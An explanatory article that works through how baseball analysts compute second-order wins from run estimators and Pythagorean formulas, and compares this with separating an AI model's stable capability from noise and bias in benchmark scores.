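# Estimating an AI model's underlying skill from sub-scores: the comparison with second-order wins in baseball

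## Skill and luck in a headline number

Second-order wins estimate how many games a baseball team would normally win with the hits, walks and other events it produced, regardless of the order in which they occurred. Analysts use them to judge how good a team is when its record may owe something to luck. In 2025, the Cleveland Guardians won 88 of their 162 games and finished first in their division, but the baseball analyst Clay Davenport (2025), in *Clay's Adjusted Standings*, calculated that a team with their component statistics would win about 75.5. No other major-league team had so wide a gap that year.

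AI models get headline numbers too. If a model correctly answers 350 of the 500 questions on a test, its developer publishes a score of 70%. That score may mislead as Cleveland's 88 wins did, because some of it may be luck that another attempt would not repeat. Even people close to the work find such numbers hard to interpret. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), describe developers of coding agents who run a standard benchmark, see the overall result shift slightly, and cannot explain why. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences between their headline scores were tiny and, as Lambert recalls in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, did not make clear which one to use.

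Many tests also produce sub-scores, which measure parts of a performance, such as a model's accuracy on geometry questions. A baseball team's walks are a sub-score in the same sense. An AI model's sub-scores might give a better estimate of its stable capability than the headline number does, as hits and walks do for a baseball team.

### How a baseball team wins

Two teams take turns batting. Each turn a batter completes against the pitcher is a plate appearance, whatever the result (MLB, *Plate Appearance (PA)*). The batter may make an out, or may get a hit by striking the ball and reaching a base safely. A single is a hit that takes the batter to first base, a double to second, and a home run all the way round the bases. The batter may also get a walk, which is a free passage to first base after four pitches outside the strike zone.

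A player scores a run by going around all three bases and returning to home plate. In each inning, each team bats until it has made three outs. A game normally lasts nine innings, and the team with more runs wins. Each team plays 162 games in a regular season.

The number of runs a team scores depends heavily on the order of events. In a 2015 article for the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, Neil Weinberg gives the example of an inning that goes single, walk, home run, then three outs. The home run scores the batter and the two runners on base, for three runs. If the home run comes first, the team scores only one run, because neither the single nor the walk that follows leads to a run. Both innings contain the same six plate appearances. Sequencing luck means the runs a team gains or loses because its hits and walks happened to come close together or far apart.

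Analysts strip out this luck in steps, and Davenport's table shows each of them:

- First-order wins are the expected wins from the runs a team actually scored and allowed.
- Second-order wins are the expected wins from the runs that its hits, walks and other events, and those of its opponents, would ordinarily produce.
- Third-order wins start from the same estimated runs and adjust them for the quality of the opponents.

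All of this assumes that timing is luck. Weinberg argues that there is no evidence that teams can control when their hits and walks come. If some teams could, a method that ignores timing would discard skill along with luck. Cleveland is an awkward example because it outperformed its underlying statistics in both 2024 and 2025. After 112 games of the 2024 season, as Paine reported in *Baseball Bytes*, the Guardians were 11 games above the record that FanGraphs estimated from those statistics, more than double the gap of any other team. For 2025, RotoWire's *The Unluckiest MLB Teams of 2025* (2025) averaged three published luck rankings and found Cleveland tied with Miami as the luckiest team in the majors. The Guardians may have been lucky twice, or they may have done something well that hits and walks do not capture, but two seasons are too few to tell.

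Second-order wins describe games that a team has already played, so they are also not a forecast. Weinberg points out that the calculation ignores everything else an analyst might know about the players. For example, a team that has just lost its best pitcher to injury keeps the same second-order wins.

### How an AI model gets a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a way of scoring them. A grader decides whether the model's answer to each item is correct. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a stored one or runs tests on code, or it may be another language model that judges the answer.

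Many current benchmarks use multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a software project. The model works on these tasks inside software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, called a scaffold (engineers often call it a harness). The headline score is usually the share of items that the model, in its scaffold, gets right.

The same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore runs each task several times when it evaluates agents. Each further attempt at the same item is called a repeated run.

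A headline score therefore depends on the scaffold, the grader and the settings as well as the model. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* offers a practitioner's guess, not backed by measurement, that small changes to each of these would completely rearrange the top five places on most benchmarks. The guess suggests how little some practitioners trust the rankings.

### Skill, bias and noise

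*evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity. A simple equation makes this more exact, and it applies to a season as well as to a benchmark:

observed score = underlying skill + bias + noise

Underlying skill is the result that a team or a model would average over many repetitions under fixed conditions. These are the conditions the reader of the score wants to know about, such as a balanced schedule for a team, or a working scaffold and a fair grader for a model. Bias is the error that arises when the actual season or test takes place under different conditions, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. Noise is the error that would average out over many repetitions.

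A team that plays mostly weak opponents has a bias in its favor, and replaying the same schedule a thousand times would not remove it. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, gives an example from AI. A newer model appeared to do better than its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. The newer model tended to add a clause limiting how many rows a query returns, which happened to avoid a defect in the scaffold. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Running the test more times with the defect in place would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

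### The size of the noise

The variance of a set of results is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the original units, such as wins or percentage points. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate. It measures the noise in a score, or how far the score would typically stray from its long-run average if someone repeated the whole measurement. When quantities are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of another, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, which is not true of standard deviations.

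If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of one game is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of winning. For a team with an even chance in every game, that is 0.25. Over 162 independent games, the variance of the win total is 162 × 0.25 = 40.5, so the standard deviation is about 6.36 wins. Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball*, checked this by simulating a thousand seasons in which all the teams were identical and a coin flip decided every game. The simulated standard deviation was 6.35 wins.

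A team with an even chance of winning each game averages 81 wins a season, but Birnbaum (2013), in *A breakdown of the luck in MLB season records*, calculates that it will win 94 or more games, or fewer than 68, in about one season in twenty. The New York Yankees won 94 games in 2025, so an average team could occasionally match them by chance.

Palmer estimates how much real teams differ in skill by subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance in wins. From 2011 to 2016, the standard deviation of team wins was 10.95, which is a variance of about 120. Luck accounts for about 40 of that. If skill and luck are independent, skill accounts for the remaining 80 or so, which is a standard deviation of 8.9 wins. Palmer compares this with luck's standard deviation of 6.4 and concludes that skill and luck are "almost equal" over a season. Because variances add, it is more accurate to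 attribute two-thirds of the variance to skill and one-third to luck. A record well above average usually overstates a team's skill. In Palmer's simulation of unequal teams, those that won 89 to 91 games had an average underlying skill of 86.5 wins.

The same arithmetic works for a benchmark. If a model scores 70% on 500 independent items, the variance for one item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The score is an average rather than a total, so its standard error is the square root of 0.21 / 500, or about 2.05 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 66% to 74%. A baseball season's standard error of 6.4 wins out of 162 is 3.9 percentage points, so this benchmark is about half as noisy. Noise falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it again would take 2,000 items.

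In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller explained this way of calculating standard errors to AI developers and suggested that they print the standard error in parentheses with every score. The simple formula assumes that items are independent, but items that share a source text are not, and standard errors that allow for such groups can be more than three times as large. The formula also needs a reasonable number of items. *Position* (2025), which warns against the usual method below a few hundred items, includes a tool-use benchmark with only 20. A score of 70% on 20 items has a standard error of about 10 points. For a model that got all 20 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though the model's ability would still be uncertain.

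The uncertainty in a score also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If a model gets the same 350 items right and the same 150 wrong on every run, its benchmark accuracy is 70% with no noise. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different 500 items could have given a different score, and the 2.05 points describe that uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test while the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

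Noise matters more when models' scores are close. Two points of noise hardly affect a comparison between 50% and 80%, but the gaps on leaderboards are often much smaller. In one public comparison of several models, *evalci* found that a third of the gaps between neighboring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What the baseball method would have to do for AI

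No established method of AI evaluation is called second-order wins, and apparently no published one is either. The closest borrowing from baseball is informal and uses a different statistic, wins above replacement, which measures how much better a player is than someone a team could easily call up from the minor leagues. In *WAC*, the blogger benn (2026) starts from that statistic and suggests judging AI products by how much they add to a general agent such as Claude Code connected to the user's own tools. This gives a sensible baseline but does not separate skill from luck. *Neural Sabermetrics with World Model* (2026) applies AI to baseball and has no bearing on how to score an AI model. It reports that a language model trained on more than seven million pitch sequences correctly predicted about 64% of next pitches.

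The comparison therefore has to draw on separate bodies of research on baseball statistics, evaluation noise, long tasks and the theory of testing. In each case, the components' usefulness depends on what noise they leave out and what noise they leave in.

In baseball, using the components removes sequencing luck but not the luck of the hits themselves, since a weak fly ball that drops between two fielders counts as a single just as a hard line drive does. The effect of an easy schedule also remains until the third-order adjustment. An AI model's geometry sub-score still depends on which geometry items the benchmark contains, and a faulty grader can distort it as easily as the headline score. Whether using sub-scores removes anything comparable to sequencing luck depends on how the benchmark combines them into a headline score.

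## How second-order wins are calculated

A baseball team's hits, walks and outs produce runs, and the runs in each game decide who wins. Luck can affect both stages. The order in which these events happen affects how many runs a team scores, and those runs may then fall in games where they turn a loss into a win. The calculation of second-order wins uses one formula to estimate the typical number of runs from hits, walks and outs, and another to estimate the typical number of wins from those runs.

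### From events to runs

The inning in the earlier example, with a single, a walk, a home run and three outs, produces one to three runs, depending on when the home run comes. If the order is random, except that the third out has to come last, and outs do not move the runners, the inning is worth two runs on average. The home run always scores the batter who hits it. The player who singled and the player who walked each have an even chance of having batted before the home run, so each adds half a run on average.

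A run estimator does the same job for a whole season, using only the totals of each event. The best-known one for teams is BaseRuns, which David Smyth developed in the early 1990s. As Tangotiger Wiki's *Base Runs* explains, it starts from a fact about scoring: every run comes either from a batter who hits a home run or from a baserunner who later gets home. A team's runs therefore equal its baserunners, times the share of them who score, plus its home runs. Smyth writes this as

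BaseRuns = A × B / (B + C) + D

- A is the number of baserunners, leaving out batters who hit home runs.
- B measures how far the team's hits and walks move runners around the bases.
- C is the number of outs.
- D is the number of home runs.

The fraction B / (B + C) is the estimated share of baserunners who score. It rises when the team hits for more bases and falls when it makes more outs. In Smyth's simplest version, the terms are

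A = H + W − HR

B = 1.02 × (1.4 × TB − 0.6 × H − 3 × HR + 0.1 × W)

C = AB − H

D = HR

H stands for hits, W for walks and HR for home runs. AB stands for at-bats, which are plate appearances excluding walks and a few rarer events. TB stands for total bases, counting one for a single, two for a double, three for a triple and four for a home run.

Suppose an invented team has 5,400 at-bats, 1,350 hits, 500 walks, 180 home runs and 2,200 total bases. A is 1,350 + 500 − 180 = 1,670 baserunners. B is 1.02 × (3,080 − 810 − 540 + 50) = 1,815.6, and C is 4,050 outs. The share of baserunners who score is 1,815.6 / 5,865.6, or about 31%. Multiplying that share by A gives about 517 runs, and adding the 180 home runs brings the estimate to about 697.

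For the six-batter inning above, the same formula gives 1.99 runs, whatever the order. Smyth designed it for teams rather than single innings, so its close agreement with the average of two is partly a coincidence. The example does show that BaseRuns makes some allowance for timing. FanGraphs' *Just Because BaseRuns Doesn’t Care About Your Feelings* describes the method as "assuming typical sequencing".

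BaseRuns multiplies where a simpler estimator would add up a fixed value for each event, because a hit both puts one more runner on base and helps the runners already there to score. If the invented team turned 135 of its outs into singles, its estimate would rise by 78 runs. Turning another 135 outs into singles would add 84 runs, because each single would now have more runners to move. FanGraphs uses BaseRuns for teams because very good offenses tend to score more than a plain sum predicts.

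Multiplying can also produce wrong estimates. Bill James, the writer who did most to popularize the statistical study of baseball, had earlier devised Runs Created, which multiplies times on base by total bases and divides by opportunities. *Tripod* (2020), a series of posts by an analyst who writes as Patriot, points out that Runs Created credits a team with eight runs if its first two batters both hit home runs. BaseRuns gives the correct answer, two, because it adds home runs as a separate term.

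The weak part of BaseRuns is the scoring share, B / (B + C), which Smyth chose because it fit the data rather than deriving it from theory. In an inning with ten walks and three outs, at most three runners can be left on base, so about seven must score, but the formula gives roughly 2.5 runs. No real team walks nearly that often over a season.

FanGraphs uses a fuller version of Smyth's formula that also counts batters hit by a pitch, stolen bases (when a runner advances without waiting for a hit), failed steals and double plays (when the defense gets two outs at once). It then scales every team's estimate by the same factor, so that the league's estimated runs add up to the runs its teams actually scored. An analyst estimates the runs a team should have allowed by applying the same formula to its opponents' batting totals.

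### Davenport's equivalent runs

The 75.5 wins for Cleveland come from a different estimator, equivalent runs, which Davenport devised himself. He first gives each team a raw rate:

raw rate = (TB + H + SH + SF + 1.5 × (W + HB + SB)) / (PA + SB + CS)

PA is plate appearances, HB is hit batters, SB is stolen bases and CS is failed steals. SH and SF are sacrifices, in which the batter makes an out but moves a runner along. Davenport then compares the team's rate with the league's:

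equivalent runs = (2 × team rate / league rate − 1) × league runs per plate appearance × plate appearances

A team whose raw rate is 5% above the league's therefore gets 10% more runs per plate appearance than average.

Apart from steals, this gives each event a fixed value. Tangotiger Wiki's *Equivalent Runs* gives these values for the American League in 2007: 0.53 runs for a single, 0.85 for a double, 1.18 for a triple, 1.51 for a home run, 0.36 for a walk and −0.13 for an ordinary out. Because equivalent runs are close to a plain sum, they give unrealistic results in extreme cases. For example, a team that drew one walk and made 27 outs in a game would get about −3 runs.

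For ordinary teams, the choice between multiplying and adding makes little difference. Patriot compared several estimators on the teams of 1961 to 2004, leaving out two strike-shortened seasons. A version of BaseRuns had a smaller typical error than equivalent runs, but two additive formulas did slightly better than both, and one was a regression fitted to the same teams.

Which events a formula counts matters more. With Cleveland's 2025 batting totals from StatMuse, a sports statistics site, Smyth's simplest version gives about 602 runs and the fuller version about 634, before any league adjustment. Davenport's figure is 622. The Guardians scored 643, beating these estimates by 41, 9 and 21 runs. The simplest version leaves out their 129 stolen bases and 60 hit batters, so the runs these produced look like good sequencing.

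The same thing happens with anything else an estimator leaves out. FanGraphs notes that BaseRuns may undervalue a team whose runners are good at getting from first base to third on a single. Such a team would score more runs than its estimate every year, and an analyst who attributed the gap to luck would be wrong.

### From runs to wins

Two teams can have the same record but very different run totals. In an example from FanGraphs, one team wins 10–0, 5–0 and 6–2 and loses 3–4 and 3–5. Another wins 2–1, 3–2 and 4–3 and loses 1–8 and 2–7. Both win three of five games, but the first outscores its opponents 27 to 11 and the second is outscored 21 to 12.

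James found a simple formula that turns such totals into an expected record. If RS is runs scored and RA is runs allowed, then

expected share of wins = RS² / (RS² + RA²)

James called it the Pythagorean formula because its three squares reminded him of the Pythagorean theorem. For the five-game teams above, the formula gives 4.3 wins and 1.2 wins. The 1998 Yankees scored 965 runs and allowed 656, which gives a 0.684 share of games won, or 110.8 wins in 162 games, compared with the 114 they actually won.

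James later found that an exponent of about 1.83 is slightly more accurate on average than 2. The lower exponent pulls every team's estimate toward an even record. It gives the 1998 Yankees 108.5 wins, which is further from their actual total than the estimate using 2.

In a 1999 article for Baseball Prospectus, Davenport tested the formula on every team in history that played at least 120 games in a season. He measured the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between actual and expected wins. The error was 4.13 wins with an exponent of 2 and 4.05 with 1.83. The best fixed exponent, 1.87, gave an error of 4.04.

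Davenport also found that the best exponent depends on how many runs are scored. He calculated the exponent that would have made the formula exactly right for each team. It was typically about 1.63 when the two sides together averaged fewer than 7 runs a game, and about 2.06 when they averaged more than 12. When runs are plentiful, the better team has more chances to pull ahead, so the same ratio of runs scored to runs allowed leads to more wins. Davenport therefore let the exponent rise with the logarithm of total runs per game, in a formula that became known as Pythagenport. This reduced the error to 3.99 wins, though he thought the gain too small to bother with in everyday use.

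Pythagenport had a flaw at very low scores. In *akousmatikoi win estimators pt 1* (2020), Patriot recounts how Smyth thought about a league in which the two teams together average one run per game. Every game there must end 1–0, so a team's share of the runs is also its share of the wins, and the exponent has to be exactly 1. Davenport's formula gives 0.45. Smyth and Patriot each arrived at a replacement, called Pythagenpat:

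exponent = ((RS + RA) / G)^0.287

G is the number of games. With one run per game, the exponent is 1, as it should be. Tangotiger Wiki's *PythagenPat* notes that analysts use powers from 0.27 to 0.29, and Patriot's best fit for the seasons from 1961 to 2019 was 0.282. Davenport gave up his own formula, Pythagenport, for PythagenPat, although Baseball Prospectus' *Glossary* still defines all three orders of wins with Pythagenport. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.83 changes Cleveland's second-order wins for 2025 by only about half a win.

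### Why the formula works

James had found a pattern without a reason for it. The mathematician Steven Miller, in *A Derivation of the Pythagorean Won-Loss Formula in Baseball*, supplied one. (This is not the Miller who wrote about error bars.) His model makes four assumptions about a team's games:

- The runs it scores and the runs it allows in a game are independent.
- Both follow Weibull distributions, a flexible family of curves that can fit many kinds of data with a single peak.
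- The two curves have the same shape, which a number γ describes, and differ only in scale.
- A score can be any number, including a fraction.

In his proof, Miller measures each score from the bottom of its distribution, which he puts at minus half a run so that whole-number scores fall in the middle of their intervals. A Weibull quantity measured this way and raised to the power γ follows an exponential distribution. If two exponential quantities are independent, the chance that the first is larger equals its mean divided by the sum of the two means. Here, the means are proportional to average runs scored and average runs allowed, each raised to the power γ. The chance of outscoring the opponent is therefore James's formula, with γ as the exponent.

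Miller checked the model on the 14 American League teams of 2004. He fitted the curves to the runs in each team's games, without using wins and losses, and got an average exponent γ of 1.79 by one method and 1.74 by another. Both are close to the exponent that best fits actual win-loss records, about 1.82, which is good evidence for the model because the estimates come from different data. The formula can still be well off for a single team. One of the 14 won 11.4 more games than the model predicted, and another won 9.8 fewer.

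Some of the model's assumptions are false. It allows teams to score fractions of a run, as Miller, Corcoran and colleagues (2014) point out in *Pythagoras at the Bat*. They also say that Miller chose the Weibull curve because it made the integrals solvable, and only afterwards checked whether it fit. Runs scored and allowed cannot be fully independent either, because a baseball game cannot end in a tie. A team with a big lead may also rest its best players, and a team with a narrow lead will bring in its best relief pitcher. Miller and colleagues find that these effects cancel out on average. They may not cancel out for every team, and a team that handles close games unusually well could beat the formula without being lucky.

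### The 2025 season

The Guardians scored 643 runs and allowed 649. That is 1,292 runs in 162 games, or 7.98 a game, so the Pythagenpat exponent is 7.98^0.287, or about 1.81. The formula gives them 49.6% of their games, or 80.3 first-order wins.

Second-order wins use equivalent runs instead of actual runs. Cleveland's own batting was worth 622 runs and its opponents' batting was worth 668. The exponent is still about 1.81, and the expected share of wins drops to 46.8%, or 75.8 wins. Davenport publishes 80.1 first-order wins and 75.5 second-order wins. His figures for other teams are also a few tenths of a win below what the formula gives by hand, and he does not explain why. The text below uses his published figures.

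Cleveland won 88 games, 12.5 more than its 75.5 second-order wins. The runs it actually scored and allowed predict 80.1 wins, and the 7.9 wins above that come from how those runs were spread across games. The other 4.6 wins come from sequencing and anything else that equivalent runs don't count. The Guardians scored 21 more runs than their batting was worth and allowed 19 fewer than their opponents' batting was worth.

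| Team | Actual wins | First-order wins | Second-order wins | Wins from the spread of runs across games | Wins from sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | 88 | 80.1 | 75.5 | +7.9 | +4.6 |
| Yankees | 94 | 97.0 | 101.4 | −3.0 | −4.4 |
| White Sox | 60 | 70.6 | 65.2 | −10.6 | +5.4 |

The Yankees lost wins at both stages, the opposite of Cleveland. They had the best second-order record in the majors, but three other teams matched or beat their 94 wins.

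The White Sox had good luck in turning batting into runs but bad luck in turning runs into wins. They scored 20 more runs than their batting would normally produce and allowed 32 fewer than their opponents' batting would, so sequencing helped them by 5.4 wins. They then won 10.6 fewer games than those runs would normally bring, the largest such shortfall of the year. They look like a 71-win team with terrible luck by first-order wins, but a 65-win team with more modest bad luck by second-order wins, because some of the runs behind the first estimate were also lucky.

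Gaps of this size are not rare. Across all 30 teams in Davenport's table, the root mean square gap between actual and expected wins was 4.6 for first-order wins and 5.1 for second-order wins. The second-order gap is larger because it includes luck at both stages, so it doesn't show that the method is worse. Both gaps are smaller than 6.4 wins, the standard deviation for a season of coin flips, which makes sense because neither stage removes the luck in the hits themselves.

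### Adjusting for opponents

Third-order wins adjust for the strength of a team's opponents. Davenport rates hitting by equivalent average, or EqA, which he scales so that the league average is always .260. He rates the pitchers a team faced by the EqA that batters had against them, so a figure below .260 means better pitching than average.

The glossary gives the link between this rating and runs: equivalent runs are 5 × outs × EqA^2.5. Runs therefore change with the 2.5th power of EqA, which suggests how to adjust them:

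adjusted runs scored = equivalent runs × (.260 / opposing pitchers' EqA)^2.5

This reproduces the adjusted runs in Davenport's table to within about one run. The Colorado Rockies, for example, faced pitchers with an EqA of .2576, so their 617 equivalent runs become 617 × (.260 / .2576)^2.5, or about 632. The hitters they faced were slightly better than average, at .2614, and the matching adjustment cuts the runs they should have allowed from 1,042 to about 1,029. With the adjusted runs, Pythagenpat gives the Rockies 45.2 wins, up from 42.9.

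The largest rise and the largest fall in a team's total in 2025 were both 2.3 wins, with the Los Angeles Dodgers falling from 95.1 to 92.8. These changes arise partly because no team plays itself. Every other team played the Rockies, who lost 119 games.

*Extending James' Pythagorean Formula for Head-to-Head Matchups* makes a similar correction for single games, using the league average and the runs both teams have scored and allowed.

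An analyst needs information about a team's opponents to remove the bias its schedule creates, just as comparing models that answered different questions requires knowing how hard the questions were. Cleveland faced pitchers who were exactly average and hitters who were slightly below average, so the correction only lowers its second-order wins from 75.5 to 75.2.

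## How well second-order wins identify good teams

### Why later games are the test

The 12.5-win gap between Cleveland's actual and second-order wins in 2025 is not evidence against second-order wins, because an estimate that leaves out luck should differ from a lucky team's record. Such an estimate shouldn't be judged by how closely it matches the record, since the record itself would match perfectly.

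A better check is to predict games that weren't used in the estimate. Most of a team's skill carries over into those games but its luck does not, so the estimate less affected by luck should predict them better. Similarly, an estimate of an AI model's stable capability must predict new results better than the headline score does.

Analysts usually measure how well an estimate predicts later results by the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that a straight-line prediction of one from the other is useless.

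### Half-seasons and full seasons

In FanGraphs' *Checking in on Pythagoras* (2025), Ben Clemens split every season from 2010 to 2024, except 2020, at the halfway point, which gave him 420 half-seasons. He compared each team's first-half actual record and Pythagorean record, which is its first-order wins as a share of games, with its actual record in the second half.

| First-half estimate | Correlation with second-half record | Root mean square error |
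|---|---|---|
| Every team at .500 | none | 0.0928 |
| Actual record | 0.547 | 0.0832 |
| Pythagorean record | 0.560 | 0.0823 |
| Average of the two | 0.565 | 0.0810 |
| Game-by-game Pythagorean record | 0.556 | 0.0771 |

The Pythagorean record had a slightly higher correlation than the actual record (0.560 versus 0.547), but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so this study alone isn't enough to show that runs predict better than wins. The average of the two records had the highest correlation.

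No estimate could have had a correlation close to 1 with second-half records, because luck affects those records too. Their spread around .500, given in the table's first row, corresponds to a variance of about 0.0086. Coin-flip luck over 81 games accounts for about 0.0031 of that, so even a forecaster who knew every team's exact skill would have reached a correlation of only about 0.80.

Clemens was disappointed that the Pythagorean record reduced squared error by only 0.73% compared with assuming every team is average. That figure is for single games, where nearly all of the variation is chance. For second-half records, the table implies a reduction of about 21%, compared with 20% for the actual record.

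His game-by-game version calculates a Pythagorean share for each game, after adding one run to both scores to handle shutouts. A 20–1 win then counts for hardly more than a 10–1 win. The error was noticeably lower than for the ordinary Pythagorean record, but the correlation was also slightly lower, so this version was no better at ordering the teams. Its estimates are simply closer to .500, which reduces the error because luck makes first-half records too extreme. Moving every ordinary Pythagorean record toward .500 by the best fixed proportion would also have produced an error of about 0.077.

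Clemens did not test BaseRuns or any other run estimator, so his results apply only to first-order wins. Direct tests of second- and third-order wins are rare. Matt Swartz ran one for Baseball Prospectus in 2010, using 150 pairs of consecutive seasons from 2005 to 2010. The correlation with a team's actual record the next year was 0.487 for actual wins, 0.493 for first-order wins, 0.504 for second-order wins and 0.485 for third-order wins. Averaging actual and second-order wins gave 0.511, the highest of the combinations he tried.

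Second-order wins did better than the other single measures, but their lead of 0.017 over actual wins is only about half its standard error. Third-order wins probably did worse because they adjust for the strength of a team's schedule, while the test was to predict the team's record. Swartz points out that the Baltimore Orioles kept facing the same strong teams in their division every year. Adjusting for a hard schedule may give a fairer view of a team but a worse forecast of its record, because the schedule will be hard again.

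Colin Wyers published a second test at Baseball Prospectus in 2013. He split seasons since 1985 into earlier and later parts and predicted teams' later records with a regression, which finds the weights that best combine several measures into one prediction. Third-order winning percentage got a weight of 0.386 and actual winning percentage got 0.127. The regression also included each team's distance from first place, its television market and its payroll, and it explained about 28% of the variation in later records.

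The three-to-one ratio is compatible with Swartz's correlations, although it looks far more decisive. When two measures are nearly the same, a small difference in how well they predict can produce a large difference in their weights. Swartz's correlations would give second-order wins nearly twice the weight of actual wins. Wyers also split each season at several points, so his cases overlap heavily and his very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

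Some evidence supports the common claim that second-order wins predict better than actual wins, but the measured advantage is small. Actual wins seem to add a little information, since Swartz's best forecast included them.

The answer also depends on how far the season has progressed and what is being forecast. In FanGraphs' *Raising, Razing, Rays-ing Expectations*, from May 2026, Ryan Blake used full seasons since 1962 to compare win estimates after each game of the season. Early on, the actual record tended to be the worst predictor of the remaining games, but it became the best predictor of the final standings from about a third of the way through. The wins a team already has count in the final standings even if they were lucky, so a forecast of the standings should include them, although an estimate of skill should not.

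### Whether teams can control the timing

If sequencing is luck, a team that beats its estimate one year should be no more likely than any other to do so the next. In FanGraphs' *The Different Ways of Defying Team Projections*, Jeff Sullivan compared the gap between teams' actual and BaseRuns wins from one year to the next, using data from 2002 to 2014, and found no visible relationship.

He also found that a statistic called Clutch, which measures whether players did better when the game was at stake, accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in these gaps over a decade. This confirms that timing produced most of the gaps, but it can't show whether the timing was skill, because a team that gets its hits at the right moments by luck will also have a high Clutch score.

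Swartz found a year-to-year correlation of 0.193 in the gap between actual and second-order wins, which suggests that about a fifth of the variance in the gaps was lasting. If the gaps are typically around five wins, the lasting differences between teams have a standard deviation of about two wins. The two parts of the gap, from events to runs and from runs to wins, had correlations of 0.103 and 0.079. With 150 pairs, chance could easily produce either of those, but it is less likely to produce 0.193.

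The Los Angeles Angels may have had a large influence on Swartz's result. From 2007 to 2010 they won 94, 100, 97 and 80 games, against third-order totals of 86, 84, 87 and 72, a surplus of 42 wins. If each season's gap were independent luck with a standard deviation of five wins, a four-season total would have a standard deviation of ten, so this surplus would be more than four standard deviations from zero. Swartz reasonably says that some team has to be the luckiest, but a surplus this large would be very rare even with 30 teams and decades of seasons to search through.

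Relief pitching is a plausible explanation. A manager can save the best relievers for close games and use the worst ones in games that are already lost. The team then allows many of its runs in games it would have lost anyway, so it can beat its expected record without any player performing better under pressure. Jay Jaffe, in a reply to Swartz at Baseball Prospectus, reported a correlation of 0.42 between a team's relief pitching and how far it beat its third-order record, compared with 0.20 for starting pitching. But the relief statistic he used gives more credit for work in close games, so relievers who were merely lucky in those games would raise both the statistic and the team's margin over its third-order record.

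Dave Cameron, in FanGraphs' *The Year BaseRuns Failed*, also suggests that a team with reliably dominant relievers could regularly beat its estimate. He adds that relievers' results are so volatile that a team would struggle to keep this up, and that nobody has shown an organization can build for good sequencing year after year. Overall, the evidence supports treating most of a typical gap as luck, but it doesn't justify assuming this for every team.

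### Skills and situations the formulas miss

Some gaps have causes other than timing. In June 2025, Kiri Oler looked for the causes of teams' gaps in FanGraphs' *Built Different or Skill Issue?*. The Detroit Tigers were scoring 4.96 runs a game, against a BaseRuns estimate of 4.61. They led the league in taking extra bases on other players' hits, which BaseRuns does not count, so she attributed their surplus to skill. The New York Mets were scoring 4.44 runs a game, against an estimate of 4.77. Their baserunning was sound, but an unusual share of their home runs came with nobody on base, so she attributed their shortfall to bad luck.

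Oler's explanations are more informative than the gaps alone, but she found them after seeing the gaps, and most teams do something unusual that could be offered as an explanation. The evidence would be stronger if teams with good baserunning went on to beat their estimates in later seasons.

FanGraphs' *Strikeout Rates, BaseRuns, and the Orioles* (2016) is a larger study of this kind. It compares how often a team's batters struck out with how far the team beat its BaseRuns estimate of runs scored, using 450 team-seasons from 2002 to 2016. Teams that struck out less did slightly better against their estimates, and strikeout rates explained about 7% of the variance.

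The article converts that 7% into 33 runs, or about three wins, by treating the variance, 481 squared runs, as if it were 481 runs. Taking the square root of 33 gives a typical effect of about six runs, or roughly half a win. The effect is larger at the extremes. The fitted line predicts a surplus of about 15 runs, or a win and a half, for the 2015 Kansas City Royals, the team with the fewest strikeouts relative to its league.

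Lopsided games are another possible source of error, since teams rest their regulars and may let a fielder pitch to save their pitchers. In another June 2025 article for FanGraphs, Oler recalculated every team's estimates without the ends of such games. From the fifth inning on, she stopped counting a game once the score was lopsided enough for the rules to allow a fielder to pitch.

After about 80 games, removing the ends of blowouts changed a team's Pythagorean record by at most three wins and its BaseRuns record by at most two. The Athletics had been outscored by 134 runs, but by only 97 with the ends of blowouts removed. The adjustment also helped the Washington Nationals, but about two-thirds of their improvement came from games they won after letting the opponent catch up from far behind. They once led 12–2 and won 12–11. Repeatedly letting big leads shrink like this may well be a real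 weakness, which the adjustment hides.

Oler showed that blowouts affect some estimates, but she did not test whether the adjusted estimates predict later games better. Clemens's game-by-game method comes closest to such a test. It also gives little weight to runs at the end of a blowout, and it did not improve the correlation over his full set of seasons.

### The 2026 Rays

By late May 2026, the Tampa Bay Rays had won 34 games and lost 18, the best record in the American League. Blake found that no other team had outperformed each of the site's win estimates by as much. The Rays had won nine of their ten games decided by a single run.

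He suspects some of this was deliberate. The Rays hit the ball more softly than any other team, but they struck out least, had the most bunt hits and were the best at running the bases on balls in play. They often hit ground balls to the side of the field where defenses leave gaps. Blake doubted the results would last all season, but he did not think they were quite a fluke.

That style of hitting may explain how the Rays got their hits, but it doesn't explain well why they won more games than those hits would normally bring, because BaseRuns already counts every hit. Good baserunning could make a team score more than its estimate. Judging by the Royals, avoiding strikeouts might add a win and a half over a season.

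In an earlier set of figures, from FanGraphs' *Pythagorean & BaseRuns Records* (2026), the Rays have 28 wins and 13 losses after 41 games, while both formulas give them 23 wins and 18 losses. They had outscored their opponents by 24 runs, close to the BaseRuns figure of 21, so nearly all of the five extra wins came from how the runs were spread across games. Contact hitting and baserunning don't obviously affect that spread, although good relief pitching might.

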